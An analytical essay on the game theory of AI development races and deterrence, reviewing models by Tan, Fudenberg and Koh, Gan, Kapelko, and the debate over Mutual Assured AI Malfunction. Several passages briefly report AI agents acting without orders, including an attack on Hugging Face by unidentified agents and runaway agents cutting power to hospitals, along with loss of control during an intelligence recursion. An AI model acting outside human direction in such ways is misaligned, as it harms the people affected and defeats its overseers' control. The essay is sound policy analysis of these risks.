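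Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or slow down their AI development at any time while safety research advances steadily. If the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. At low risk, the firms cannot keep to a safe pace. At intermediate risk, they may either race or keep to a safe pace. At high risk, a permanent race is no longer stable, because the firm in front gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. The danger depends on the most advanced AI, so only the firm in front can reduce it by slowing down.

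Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, although governments want more than profits. They find that secrecy makes restraint harder at intermediate risk, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and his colleagues found that knowledge made a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model could use it only to decide how many corners to cut. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can use it to detect that a rival has stopped holding back, and respond by racing.

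Monitoring might make restraint stable when the catastrophe is not bad enough to do so alone. In Gan's prisoner's dilemma, a country that catches its rival cheating in time can resume the race, so the cheater loses its advantage. With his numbers, a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough that cheating isn't worthwhile, though a country that tried it anyway would still succeed about two times in three. Restraint also becomes less stable over time, because both countries keep adding chips during the pause and a cheater could therefore catch up faster. In his main example, voluntary cooperation holds for only about 19 months.

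### The cost that governments see

Governments act on their own estimates of the risk. Suppose the true risks in the two-state example are 20 and 30 per cent, but both governments think they are 5 and 7.5 per cent. Restraint is then stable only if C is above 130, and C must be above 282.5 for restraint to be the best choice whatever the rival does. A government may therefore accept that AI could kill everyone and still race because it thinks the chance is small.

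Roussel and his colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising. Among other evidence, they cite the open letters of 2023, a poll that year in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI threatened humanity, the creation of government AI safety institutes, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. This evidence shows that concern was widespread, but most of it dates from 2023 and 2024, and one poll cannot show a trend. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. However, the paper came out before the attack on Hugging Face, which may have changed some minds.

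Defeat may also seem more real to a government than catastrophe does. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), governments see a loss of sovereignty as certain and immediate but catastrophe as a later possibility, so risk-averse governments race harder. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. This formula has no term for catastrophe, so its result that every country races is unsurprising. It may fairly describe how some officials think, but it cannot show that they would still think that way if they expected a disaster.

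Two governments may also disagree about the cost, or one country may really be less exposed. The table shows what would happen in the two-state example if each government knew the other's estimate of C.

| One government's C | The other government's C | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | Both hold back or both race, depending on trust |
| 40 | 20 | Both race |
| 100 | 20 | Only the less worried government races |
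| 100 | 40 | Both hold back |

One sceptical government can thus start a race that a moderately worried one would have preferred to avoid. The sceptic does even better against a very worried rival, because it can race unopposed and, by its own reckoning, score 4 points instead of the 3 from joint restraint. This gives governments a reason to sound less worried than they are. It also gives a worried government a reason to share its evidence, because raising the sceptic's estimate from 20 to just above 25 would make joint restraint stable.

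A government may agree about the catastrophe and still value its own country's survival differently from humanity's. If it ignores deaths abroad and future generations, its C, the loss it assigns to the catastrophe, will be smaller, but the loss of its whole population should still count for a great deal. Restraint is harder to sustain if the government considers domination by a rival as bad as extinction. Suppose that losing the race in the two-state example means losing C points instead of 5. Joint restraint is still stable when C is above 25, because neither state loses the race if both hold back. But at a C of 40, each state must now be 85 per cent sure that its rival will hold back, up from 37 per cent, for restraint to be the better choice. The required confidence falls as C grows, but never below about 64 per cent, and restraint is never best against a rival that is certain to race.

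In Roussel and his colleagues' winner-takes-all model, the same belief, that total defeat is as bad as losing control, rules out a stable agreement even when the rivals are evenly matched. They measure the harm of losing control by how much worse it is than total defeat, so for a government that sees no difference between the two, the harm is zero. Armstrong and his colleagues mention teams that hate each other so much that they would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but leave them out of the model. Compton, by contrast, preferred Nazi rule to the risk of burning the atmosphere.

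A country's leaders also have interests of their own. Roussel and his colleagues point out that an American president's party has to win an election every four years, which favours short-term results over the nation's long-term interest. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests that a leader who expects to die of old age might also want superintelligence built soon for the chance to live almost indefinitely. The post's author replies that government leaders, at least, do not seem to be taking this into account.

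## The argument that a shared catastrophe deters nobody

In most of these models, a bad enough catastrophe gives governments a reason to hold back, at least if they trust each other. David Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University in Sydney, argues that no catastrophe is bad enough to do this. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, he writes that mutual assured destruction is "no longer a deterrent; it is merely a baseline condition". In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, released in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, he claims that when a disaster would hit both sides equally, its size does not affect the decision to race.

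If Tan is right, there is little point in persuading governments that they share the danger, because they will race anyway. His algebra is mostly correct, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one he draws.

### How the size of the disaster cancels out

Tan imagines two rival states that can each deploy an AGI. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

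- V, the value of the AI
- π, the probability that the AI is aligned (the Greek letter has nothing to do with circles here)
- D, the cost of ruin to each side if the AI is misaligned
- I, the investment the leader has to make to deploy it
- S, the follower's share of the value, which Tan expects to be close to 0

The payoffs are:

leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The follower saves the cost of the investment but suffers the same ruin as the leader if the AI is misaligned. A state wants to deploy first once leading pays better than following. To find that point, Tan sets the two payoffs equal. The term (1 − π)D appears on both sides, so it cancels, which leaves the preemption threshold:

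V = I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π)

He then asks when the leader can expect to gain anything by deploying. Its payoff is above zero only when V exceeds what he calls the survival threshold:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ ((1 − S)π)

Between the two thresholds lies the "suicide region", where a state would rather lead than follow even though it expects to lose by leading.

Suppose V is 100, π is 0.5, I is 10, S is 0 and D is 200. The preemption threshold is then 20 and the survival threshold is 220, so an AI worth 100 falls in the suicide region between them. Leading yields −60 and following yields −100. If D rises to 1,000, leading yields −460 and following yields −500, so leading is still 40 points better. The preemption threshold stays at 20, but the survival threshold rises to 1,020. This is why Tan says that a worse disaster widens the suicide region instead of deterring anyone. The width of the region is the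 survival threshold minus the preemption threshold, but his paper prints the subtraction the other way round, which reverses the sign.

Tan also considers a planner who cares about both states. The planner counts the ruin twice, once for each state, and so waits to deploy until V reaches 420 in the example with a D of 200. Even a state that deployed only when it expected to gain would deploy too early, because it would ignore its rival's losses.

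D cancels only if a state suffers as much from its rival's failure as from its own. The two states need not suffer equally, because each compares its own losses as leader with its own losses as follower. D would still cancel if it were 200 for one state and 1,000 for the other. But if a rival's accident would do a country only half as much harm as one of its own, then at a D of 200 following would yield −50 and leading −60. The country would rather follow, and a larger D would strengthen that preference. Tan's result therefore applies only when a loss of control would harm the other state as much as the one that caused it.

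### Deploying or waiting

A third possibility is that neither state deploys, so there is no prize and no ruin, and both get 0. Tan uses this zero to define the survival threshold but leaves it out of the comparison that he says drives the race. The check below includes it. The check uses his payoffs, but it is an original calculation, not taken from his paper or any published criticism of it.

Assume that moving first forestalls the rival, as it would if the winner dominated everyone else. Deploying then yields −60 whatever the rival had planned. Waiting yields −100 if the rival deploys and 0 if it does not, so if the chance that the rival will deploy is p, waiting is worth −100p on average. Preemption pays only if p is above 60 per cent. When D is 1,000, the choice is between −460 and −500p, and p has to be above 92 per cent. In general, with S at 0, deploying is better only if

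p > 1 − (πV − I) ÷ ((1 − π)D)

The harm from a disaster, D, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between the two. It does affect the choice between deploying and waiting. Deploying first makes sense only if a state is sure enough that its rival will deploy, and the worse the disaster, the surer it has to be. Inside the suicide region, the two states are in a stag hunt, where both do best if both wait, but each does better to deploy if the other will.

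The assumption about forestalling makes preemption look as attractive as possible. If both states might rush and were equally likely to finish first, the required figures would rise from 60 to 75 per cent and from 92 to 96 per cent. If the leader could not stop its rival from deploying a second AI with a separate 50 per cent chance of failure, the leader's expected payoff at a D of 200 would be −135, even if it kept the whole prize, so it would do better to stand aside and accept −100.

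Tan has a partial answer. Abraham and her colleagues found that joint restraint can be stable, but Tan says their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. If p is close to 100 per cent, he is right that a larger D changes nothing. But that result then depends on near-certainty about the rival, which the model does not explain. The rival faces the same payoffs, so it too would lose 60 by deploying, and would do so only if it expected to be beaten otherwise.

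Tan himself relies on this when he discusses monitoring. He expects that if reliable inspections showed a rival would be unable to deploy for a long time, the leader would stop worrying about preemption and "step off the ledge", even inside the suicide region. The leader would have learned only that p is low, with V, π and D unchanged. Tan also warns that inspections could backfire near the end of the race, because a state that discovers its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

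Waiting has another benefit that the thresholds leave out. Tan assumes that the chance of alignment grows with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. If three years of research gave a 50 per cent chance, six would give 75 per cent and nine would give 87.5 per cent. With V still at 100 and D at 200, the payoffs would change as follows:

| Years of safety research | Leader | Follower | Average |
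|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −60 | −100 | −80 |
| 6 | 15 | −50 | −17.5 |
| 9 | 52.5 | −25 | 13.75 |

Two states with equal chances of leading should both want to wait nine years rather than three. But after six years, the leader could expect to gain by deploying regardless of what its rival did, so the two states would need some way to hold each other to the longer wait. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, notes that Tan's thresholds are based on payoffs at a single moment and leave out the value of waiting while safety research improves. Tan says he has left calculating that value for future work.

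He also writes that a player who waits has no effect on the likelihood of a global catastrophe. That may be true of a follower who can only watch, but a leader with time to spare can lower the risk by waiting, as people who want a lead for safety's sake point out. In Gan's simulation, if the leader alone pauses for 12 months, the longest it can wait without letting its rival overtake it, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80 to 29 per cent. A joint pause of the same length lowers it only slightly further, to 27 per cent. Both figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's project.

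In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a different result from Tan's. As in their other model, a disaster would end both firms' profits, but in this one a firm that stops cannot start again. Suppose another month of development would permanently raise a firm's profits by 2 per cent but carry a 3 per cent chance of ending them. The firm would do better to stop if its rival stops too. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, both stop by a definite point, which comes earlier when the danger is greater. The shared disaster does not cancel out, because the firms are choosing between continuing and stopping rather than between first and second place.

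Their result is less comforting when firms cannot see or trust each other. If news of a stop travels slowly, or each firm thinks the other may be the type that never stops, they can race until disaster is certain. Better monitoring can do harm at first, because a firm that expects to find out quickly may wait for its rival to stop first. The firm that comes second in this model still makes some money, whereas Tan's follower gets almost nothing, so the model does not test his claim under winner-takes-all conditions.

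A stag hunt does fit what some people in the race say they want. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would favour a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

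### The saviour premium

Tan has a stronger argument, which begins when a state thinks its own AI is more likely to be aligned than its rival's. The advantage of leading over following then gains an extra term:

D × (own π − rival's π)

He calls this the saviour premium, the harm that a state expects to prevent by getting there before someone more dangerous. With D at 200, a state that puts its own π at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.4 has a saviour premium of 20. It would want to lead even if the AI were worthless, because leading would yield −110 and following −120.

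The premium also weakens the restraint that D provides in the choice between deploying and waiting. The table extends the earlier check.

| D | Leading | Following an equally safe rival | Preemption pays if p is above | Following a rival whose π is 0.4 | Preemption pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −60 | −100 | 60% | −120 | 50% |
| 1,000 | −460 | −500 | 92% | −600 | 77% |
| 10,000 | −4,960 | −5,000 | 99% | −6,000 | 83% |

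As D grows, the value of p above which a state would deploy approaches 100 per cent if the rival seems equally safe, but only 83 per cent if the rival seems less safe. When D is enormous, the prize hardly matters and a state wants the lowest chance of ruin. With a less safe rival, deploying brings a 50 per cent chance of ruin, while waiting brings a 60 per cent chance if the rival deploys and none if it does not. Waiting is therefore more dangerous once p exceeds five-sixths, or about 83 per cent. A state that thought its rival had only a 10 per cent chance of building an aligned AI would deploy once p passed 56 per cent, even if it cared only about avoiding catastrophe.

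Both states can hold this belief at once, though at least one of them must be wrong. Suppose each state's true chance of alignment is 40 per cent, but each estimates its own at 50 per cent. At a D of 200, they should deploy first only if p is above 75 per cent, but their mistake lowers that threshold to 50 per cent. A state that knows its rival is overestimating its own chance also has more reason to expect the rival to deploy, which raises p towards the lower threshold. Tan sees this thinking in public statements by Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, each of whom has presented his own company as a safer alternative to someone else's. Nobody has yet compared developers well enough to say which of them, if any, is right.

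A state that believes its safety methods are better may be right, and if its rival is certain to deploy, deploying first does lower the chance of ruin from 60 to 50 per cent. The state could also teach its rival the methods. Raising the rival's π from 0.4 to 0.5 would increase the required figure from 50 to 60 per cent at a D of 200, and from 77 to 92 per cent at a D of 1,000. This gives some extra support to Rendall and colleagues' advice to share safety research, since sharing removes a motive for preemption as well as making accidents less likely.

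### The comparison with nuclear weapons

To show how AI differs from nuclear weapons, Tan applies a similar formula to a nuclear first strike. Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be fired, and D is the cost of retaliation. A state that waits survives, so he gives waiting a payoff of 0. Striking is worthwhile only if the value of victory exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

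The preemption threshold rises with D, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Tan contrasts this with AI, where D does not affect the threshold.

But this formula is the same as his survival threshold for AI when S is 0, and the numbers used above give the same answer, 220. The two cases differ because he compares a nuclear attack with peace, but compares deploying AI with deployment by the rival. D would have deterred there too if he had compared deploying AI with nobody deploying it. Nuclear weapons would have looked much less stable if he had asked whether a government would rather strike first or be struck. Schelling called the worry that the other side will strike first the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

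A nuclear state that waits can deter an attack because it has weapons that would survive to retaliate. In Tan's model, a state that waits can do nothing to a rival that deploys. The rival holds back only if it thinks its own AI is likely enough to fail. A government that thought its AI had a 90 per cent chance of being aligned would expect to gain 60 points by deploying at a D of 200, and would go ahead even if it was sure that everyone else would wait. Governments could disagree about the chance of failure, whereas nuclear powers have had no comparable disagreement about whether a warhead destroys a city.

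### Whether a smaller disaster would change anyone's mind

Tan expects a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", to do little by itself to make governments cooperate, although many people hope it would frighten them into doing so, as Chernobyl changed attitudes to nuclear power. His examples include a trading agent that sets off a financial crash and a system that cuts power to hospitals to balance the electricity grid. Governments might then raise their estimates of D, but D does not affect the preemption threshold, and if each thought itself the safer builder, they would race harder. He makes an exception for a disaster bad enough to bring in new rules that change the payoffs.

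The prediction looks too strong. If a warning shot persuaded two equally safe states that D was 1,000 rather than 200, each would have to be 92 per cent sure that its rival would deploy before deploying itself, up from 60 per cent. A disaster would probably also lower everyone's estimate of π. If both states' estimates fell from 0.5 to 0.3 while D stayed at 200, the required certainty would rise to 86 per cent. Tan's preemption threshold would also rise, from 20 to 33, but an AI worth 100 would still exceed it.

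The effect of an accident would depend on whose it was. If a state concluded only that its rival was careless, and lowered the rival's π to 0.3 while keeping its own at 0.5, the required figure would fall from 60 to 43 per cent. A disaster that each side could blame on the other's incompetence might therefore speed up the race, as Tan says. A disaster at a developer with a good reputation, or at several developers at once, would be harder to dismiss as incompetence.

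### Making the leader pay, or share

Tan thinks fear of the disaster cannot restrain anyone, so he proposes changing the payoffs. One way is to make the leader, but not the follower, liable for a sum of money. The leader would deposit the money before deployment, in escrow or through a catastrophe bond, and forfeit it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. The penalty has to apply before the disaster because nobody would be left to collect the money after an existential one.

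Tan calculates that the liability should be 2D, or 400 in the example where D is 200. That raises the preemption threshold to 420, the point at which his planner would deploy. A liability of D would raise the threshold to 220, which is enough to close the suicide region as he first defines it. While V is 100, a liability of only 80 would make leading no better than following, but the larger sums are needed because he expects V to keep growing.

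His equations don't match his description. In his equations, the leader loses the deposit only if the AI turns out to be misaligned, but he says the leader would forfeit it for any uncertified deployment. A certain loss deters more than a possible one, so in the example a deposit of 200 would have the effect he attributes to 400.

Tan concedes that no state or company could put up twice the cost of global ruin, and suggests that liability is best suited to disasters that people would survive. He adds that a smaller sum would still help. The choice between deploying and waiting supports this, since a liability of 40 raises the required certainty about the rival from 60 to 80 per cent.

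His other remedy is to share the prize. He adapts the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020 as a promise by AI companies to give away part of any extreme profits. If the follower were sure of a large enough share, it would have less to fear from coming second. To bring the preemption threshold up to the planner's, that share has to be

S = (1 − π)D ÷ (I + 2(1 − π)D)

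This is about 48 per cent when D is 200 and 49.5 per cent when D is 1,000, so the winner would have to give away almost half. Giving away less would still help somewhat. For example, if the follower gets 20 per cent, preemption is worthwhile only when the rival is more than 78 per cent likely to deploy.

Tan sees the two remedies as complementary because liability makes unsafe deployment more expensive and sharing makes defeat less frightening. But he also assumes that the winner would dominate its rival completely, and nobody could make a state that powerful keep its promise to share. Military supremacy is also harder to divide than profits. A promise to share would be most believable if the winner's advantage were limited, but then states would also have the least fear of coming second.

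Kapelko objects that Tan's remedies all need an outside authority with the power to coerce the players, and that no such authority stands above states. Kapelko also corrects the condition that Tan gives for the suicide region to exist. The region exists whenever

D > IS ÷ ((1 − 2S)(1 − π))

When the winner takes everything, S is 0 and any possible disaster, however small, is enough to create the region. If the follower's share is 10 per cent and the other numbers stay the same, D only has to exceed 2.5. The condition printed in Tan's paper is close to a different condition, for whether an AI of a given value falls short of the survival threshold.

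Kapelko's alternative is a voluntary broker that would help AI laboratories find partners to share computing power, data and discoveries with. The broker would charge a fee on each deal and spend it on alignment research. Laboratories would take part because using the broker would cost less than arranging the deals themselves. As the research raised π, the survival threshold would fall until it met the preemption threshold and the suicide region closed.

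Laboratories that pool their resources could also build AGI sooner. Kapelko sets the fee to match this extra risk, but acknowledges that the scheme depends on what the research produces, because alignment research can make AI more capable as well as safer. If too much of the money goes to research that makes AI more capable, the broker speeds up the race, and arranging more deals does not help.

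## What is left for deterrence to do

Threats are an older way for governments to change a rival's payoffs than deposits, shared profits or a broker. Threatening to retaliate after a rival's AI has escaped would achieve little in the worst cases, so researchers who still see a use for deterrence focus on the period when the rival is building the AI.

### Punishing an accident

Losing control of an AI would be an accident, but a threat of punishment could still make the builder more careful, just as the prospect of a lawsuit makes a factory owner repair a boiler. But if the accident would kill everyone in the builder's country, a threat to bomb that country gives the builder no further reason to take care. The punishment would also come too late to save anyone, and there might be nobody left to carry it out.

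Threats are more useful against accidents that people would survive. If a foreign company's runaway agents cut off power to a country's hospitals, that country's government could impose sanctions, and the prospect of sanctions might persuade other governments to supervise their companies better. But the government would first have to find out whose agents they were. When Hugging Face disclosed July's attack, it did not know whose agents were responsible.

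Nuclear powers mostly try to deter each other from using weapons they already have. A threat meant to prevent an AI accident has to come earlier, while the rival is deciding whether to build the system or how closely to supervise it. Building a superintelligence would probably take large data centres and many months, so another country might notice the project in time to object.

But development is harder to deter than use. A nuclear power gives up very little by not firing its missiles, whereas a country that stops developing AI gives up income, medical research and military strength. Most leading developers have also already started. Schelling distinguished deterrence, which discourages someone from starting, from "compellence", which makes someone act or stop. He thought compellence was usually harder, partly because a government that complies is seen to give in. Demanding that companies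 shut down today's projects would be compellence, while demanding that they never take some further step is closer to deterrence, provided both sides can recognise the step.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed such a demand in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argued that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into lasting dominance. They named the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in imitation of MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja, a colleague at the centre, later answered the paper's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

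A bid for a monopoly on superintelligence would trigger sabotage. The clearest example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and each generation designs the next. A government that detected one would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest measures gives the rival a chance to back down.

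Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to consider sabotage whether or not anyone adopts their proposals. To make the standoff more stable, they want governments to:

- discuss which projects they would consider threatening, and keep revising the list
- explain how their responses would escalate
- avoid fortifying data centres in ways that a rival might read as preparation for a breakout
- accept inspections, some of which AI could carry out

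Under MAIM, each side deliberately leaves its expensive AI project open to attack. This has a precedent in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences and so left their own cities exposed. Each could accept this because it could still retaliate with its own missiles.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complain that *Superintelligence Strategy* does not make clear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. It is both, as Delaney concluded in a later review of the debate. Someone could accept the prediction that states will sabotage one another and still think a government should try to prevent this.

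### Fear of a rival's victory and fear of its mistakes

MAIM combines two reasons for stopping a rival. The rival may succeed and dominate everyone else, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use a superintelligence only peacefully. The rival may also lose control of its AI, which they consider a particular danger during a recursion, when AI systems would design their successors with wide freedom and little human supervision.

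The fear of an accident gives more countries a reason to object. Japan does not expect the United States to conquer it, so an American monopoly on superintelligence might not worry it much. But if an escaped American AI would harm every country, Japan is in as much danger as China. Hendrycks and Khoja write that "even allies would justifiably be gravely concerned" by a recursion. An ally would hardly bomb an American data centre, but it could object in other ways. The Netherlands, for example, could withhold the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, which only a Dutch company makes.

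The two fears often call for different responses, as the table shows.

| Response to a rival's project | If the fear is domination | If the fear is an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Steal a copy of its AI | Helps, by narrowing the rival's lead | Makes matters worse, because a second country can now lose control |
| Obtain a promise to share power and profits | Helps, if the promise is believable | Does not help |
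| Teach the rival better alignment methods | May make matters worse, because its AI will obey it more reliably | Helps |
| Delay the rival's project | Helps if others catch up | Helps if developers use the time to make AI safer |
| Agree that neither side will start a recursion, and inspect | Helps | Helps |

In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM suggests that stealing a rival's model is a kind of maiming, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. This makes sense only if the worry is that one country will dominate the other.

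A government that feared accidents would also have to limit its own project. If it threatened to sabotage a foreign recursion while starting one at home, its rivals would reasonably conclude that it wanted to win the race. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own, which would make it easier for the United States to agree to slow down.

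### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear retaliation dependable. They think AI deterrence clearly lacks four of them: an obvious line, warning that a rival has crossed it, certainty about who is responsible, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: whether the means of retaliation would survive an attack, whether retaliation would work, and whether the weapons would stay under control. The table shows where nuclear and AI deterrence differ most.

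| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the threat | To punish an attack | To stop a project before it succeeds |
| Visibility | Satellites and radar can detect a missile launch. | Outsiders can see large data centres, but cannot easily tell what the AI inside them can do. |
| Attribution | A missile's path usually shows who fired it. | A missile strike on a data centre would be easy to trace. Covert sabotage might not be. |
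| Speed | An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour. | Disputed. A recursion might take days, or it might take years. |
| Crossing the line | Launching a nuclear weapon | Automating AI research, which can happen by degrees |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation, when its purpose is to act first. They are right that a saboteur does not need a force that can survive a first strike, so several of Wohlstetter's hurdles no longer apply. But acting first makes the visibility problem worse, because a government has to judge what its rival is about to do instead of responding to an attack it knows has happened.

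They also say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project no matter who the saboteur might be. That is true if the aim is only to make projects fail. But they also want small attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, and an anonymous attack is a poor warning. Engineers might mistake it for a software fault, and even if they recognised it as sabotage, their government would not know whose demands to meet. Since July, it has also been possible that somebody else's AI agents broke in without orders.

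### Recognising the line

A line is useful only if a country cannot reach the forbidden result without crossing it, rivals can tell when a country does, and governments can explain to one another where it is. These are the first three of seven conditions for deterrence in David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Abecassis doubts that a ban on recursion meets these three.

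Deterrence is difficult partly because automation arrives gradually. Amodei wrote in 2026 that AI had already begun to speed up its own development, yet people still direct the research. If a company hands over a few more tasks to AI each month, the change in any one month may never be big enough to justify an attack by a rival. Abecassis compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor takes what it wants in pieces too small to fight over. He also thinks a line drawn at full automation is about as late as possible. If the recursion then took only days or weeks, nobody would have time to respond.

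Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier line if recursion proved too late. They also argue that a line need not be precise. American generals have said that the United States might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how devastating, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Vague threats can thus be compatible with restraint, though rivals may have left the grid alone for other reasons. The example also poses a problem for MAIM, because the same threat might deter China from a cyberattack on American AI projects.

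Vagueness also does harm when the facts are unclear. Sarah Kreps argues in her contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that ambiguity in the period before AGI raises the risk of miscalculation. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* similarly argues that rivals cannot see each other's progress well enough for MAIM's threat to be stable. In early July, even OpenAI's managers did not understand what their own agents were doing, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less.

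False alarms could be common even with good spies. If 50 of 1,000 large AI projects were running a recursion, spies who correctly identified 90 per cent of those and wrongly suspected 10 per cent of the rest would flag 45 dangerous projects and 95 harmless ones. If every flagged project were then sabotaged, about two in three of the targets would be harmless.

Inspections would reduce the errors, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't make the threat until it knows that its rival has crossed the line, and it needs inspections to know that. Hendrycks and Khoja propose starting with ordinary espionage, which they think would work well because most AI companies have poor security, and adding inspections later. This is plausible for now, but it relies on a weakness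 that companies have good reasons to fix, since better security also protects their models from criminals.

### Whether sabotage would be enough

A threat can fail to deter even if everyone believes it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, that a state loses its AI programme if it gives in to MAIM, and loses much the same thing if it defies MAIM and the sabotage succeeds. Defiance at least offers some chance of keeping the programme.

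Suppose a state values a finished superintelligence at 100, a sabotaged project at −10 for the wasted money, and stopping at 0. Sabotage then has to succeed more than about 91 per cent of the time before stopping is the better choice. If successful sabotage also brings a punishment worth −100, a success rate of about 48 per cent is enough. But if sabotage only delays the project, leaving the state a 30 per cent chance of finishing it later, no success rate is high enough without extra punishment, because even a project certain to be sabotaged has an expected value of 20.

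Abecassis expects sabotage to delay AI projects rather than stop them. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached, and AI developers can restart interrupted training from a saved copy. In exercises he took part in, where players act as governments racing to superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept going at a slower pace. He notes that the sample is limited and that players do not face a real war. Still, the exercises suggest that a state determined to deter a project would have to threaten more than the project itself. That would be deterrence by punishment rather than by denial, and Abecassis considers punishment more likely to lead to escalation.

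Wildeford and Delaney add that a government could move its research underground, spread it across many sites or rebuild what it lost. Hendrycks and Khoja consider such protection expensive and slow, because the largest data centres are hard to hide or bury and defending them would take money and time away from research. They also argue that MAIM could be useful even if it didn't prevent superintelligence. A threat aimed specifically at recursion might push developers towards less risky methods, and a state that fortified its projects and refused to talk would reveal its intentions.

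The last of these claims seems too strong, since a government might fortify its data centres either because it wants to dominate the world or because it has read that its rivals plan to attack them.

A delay also might not make an accident less likely, because a company under attack might spend the extra months on repairs and security, then hurry to make up the lost time.

### Attacking a nuclear power

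A state makes a preventive attack when it expects its rival to be more dangerous later. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 for this reason. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s, and Soviet officials hinted at an attack in 1969, but neither country attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons, but Iran, like Iraq, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

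*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines when AGI could tempt states to attack preventively. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025) that the paper finds an attack most likely if leaders expect explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country to keep its lead.

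Fear of domination by a rival and fear of an AI that escapes human control could together lead a government to attack the rival's project, even if neither fear would justify an attack alone. For example, a government might think that these two outcomes and a nuclear war would all be equally bad. An attack would halve the chance that the project ends in either of the first two, but would carry a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war. The attack is then worthwhile if the project has more than a 20 per cent chance of ending badly. A government that saw only a 15 per cent chance of domination would hold back. If it also saw a separate 15 per cent chance of the AI escaping control, the total would be 30 per cent and it would attack.

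A government that takes warnings about a loss of control seriously has a stronger reason to restrain its own developers, but also a stronger reason to attack another country's. Clark sees a similar dilemma in whether to tell policymakers how much powerful AI might change the world. Keeping leaders ignorant would leave them unprepared for a real danger. But anyone who persuades a government that a foreign project could kill its people should also be able to offer it an alternative to attacking.

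MAIM's threats might provoke a threat in return. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they think a missile strike on an American data centre would be even more dangerous. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could also protect its projects and promise massive retaliation for any sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a badly coordinated version of MAIM.

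According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and warn that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. They accept that poor intelligence makes conflict more likely, but blame the race to superintelligence for that. They also suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' AI. This is a fair defence of MAIM as a prediction, but to defend it as a recommendation they also have to show that agreed steps of escalation would make war less likely, and nobody has been able to test that.

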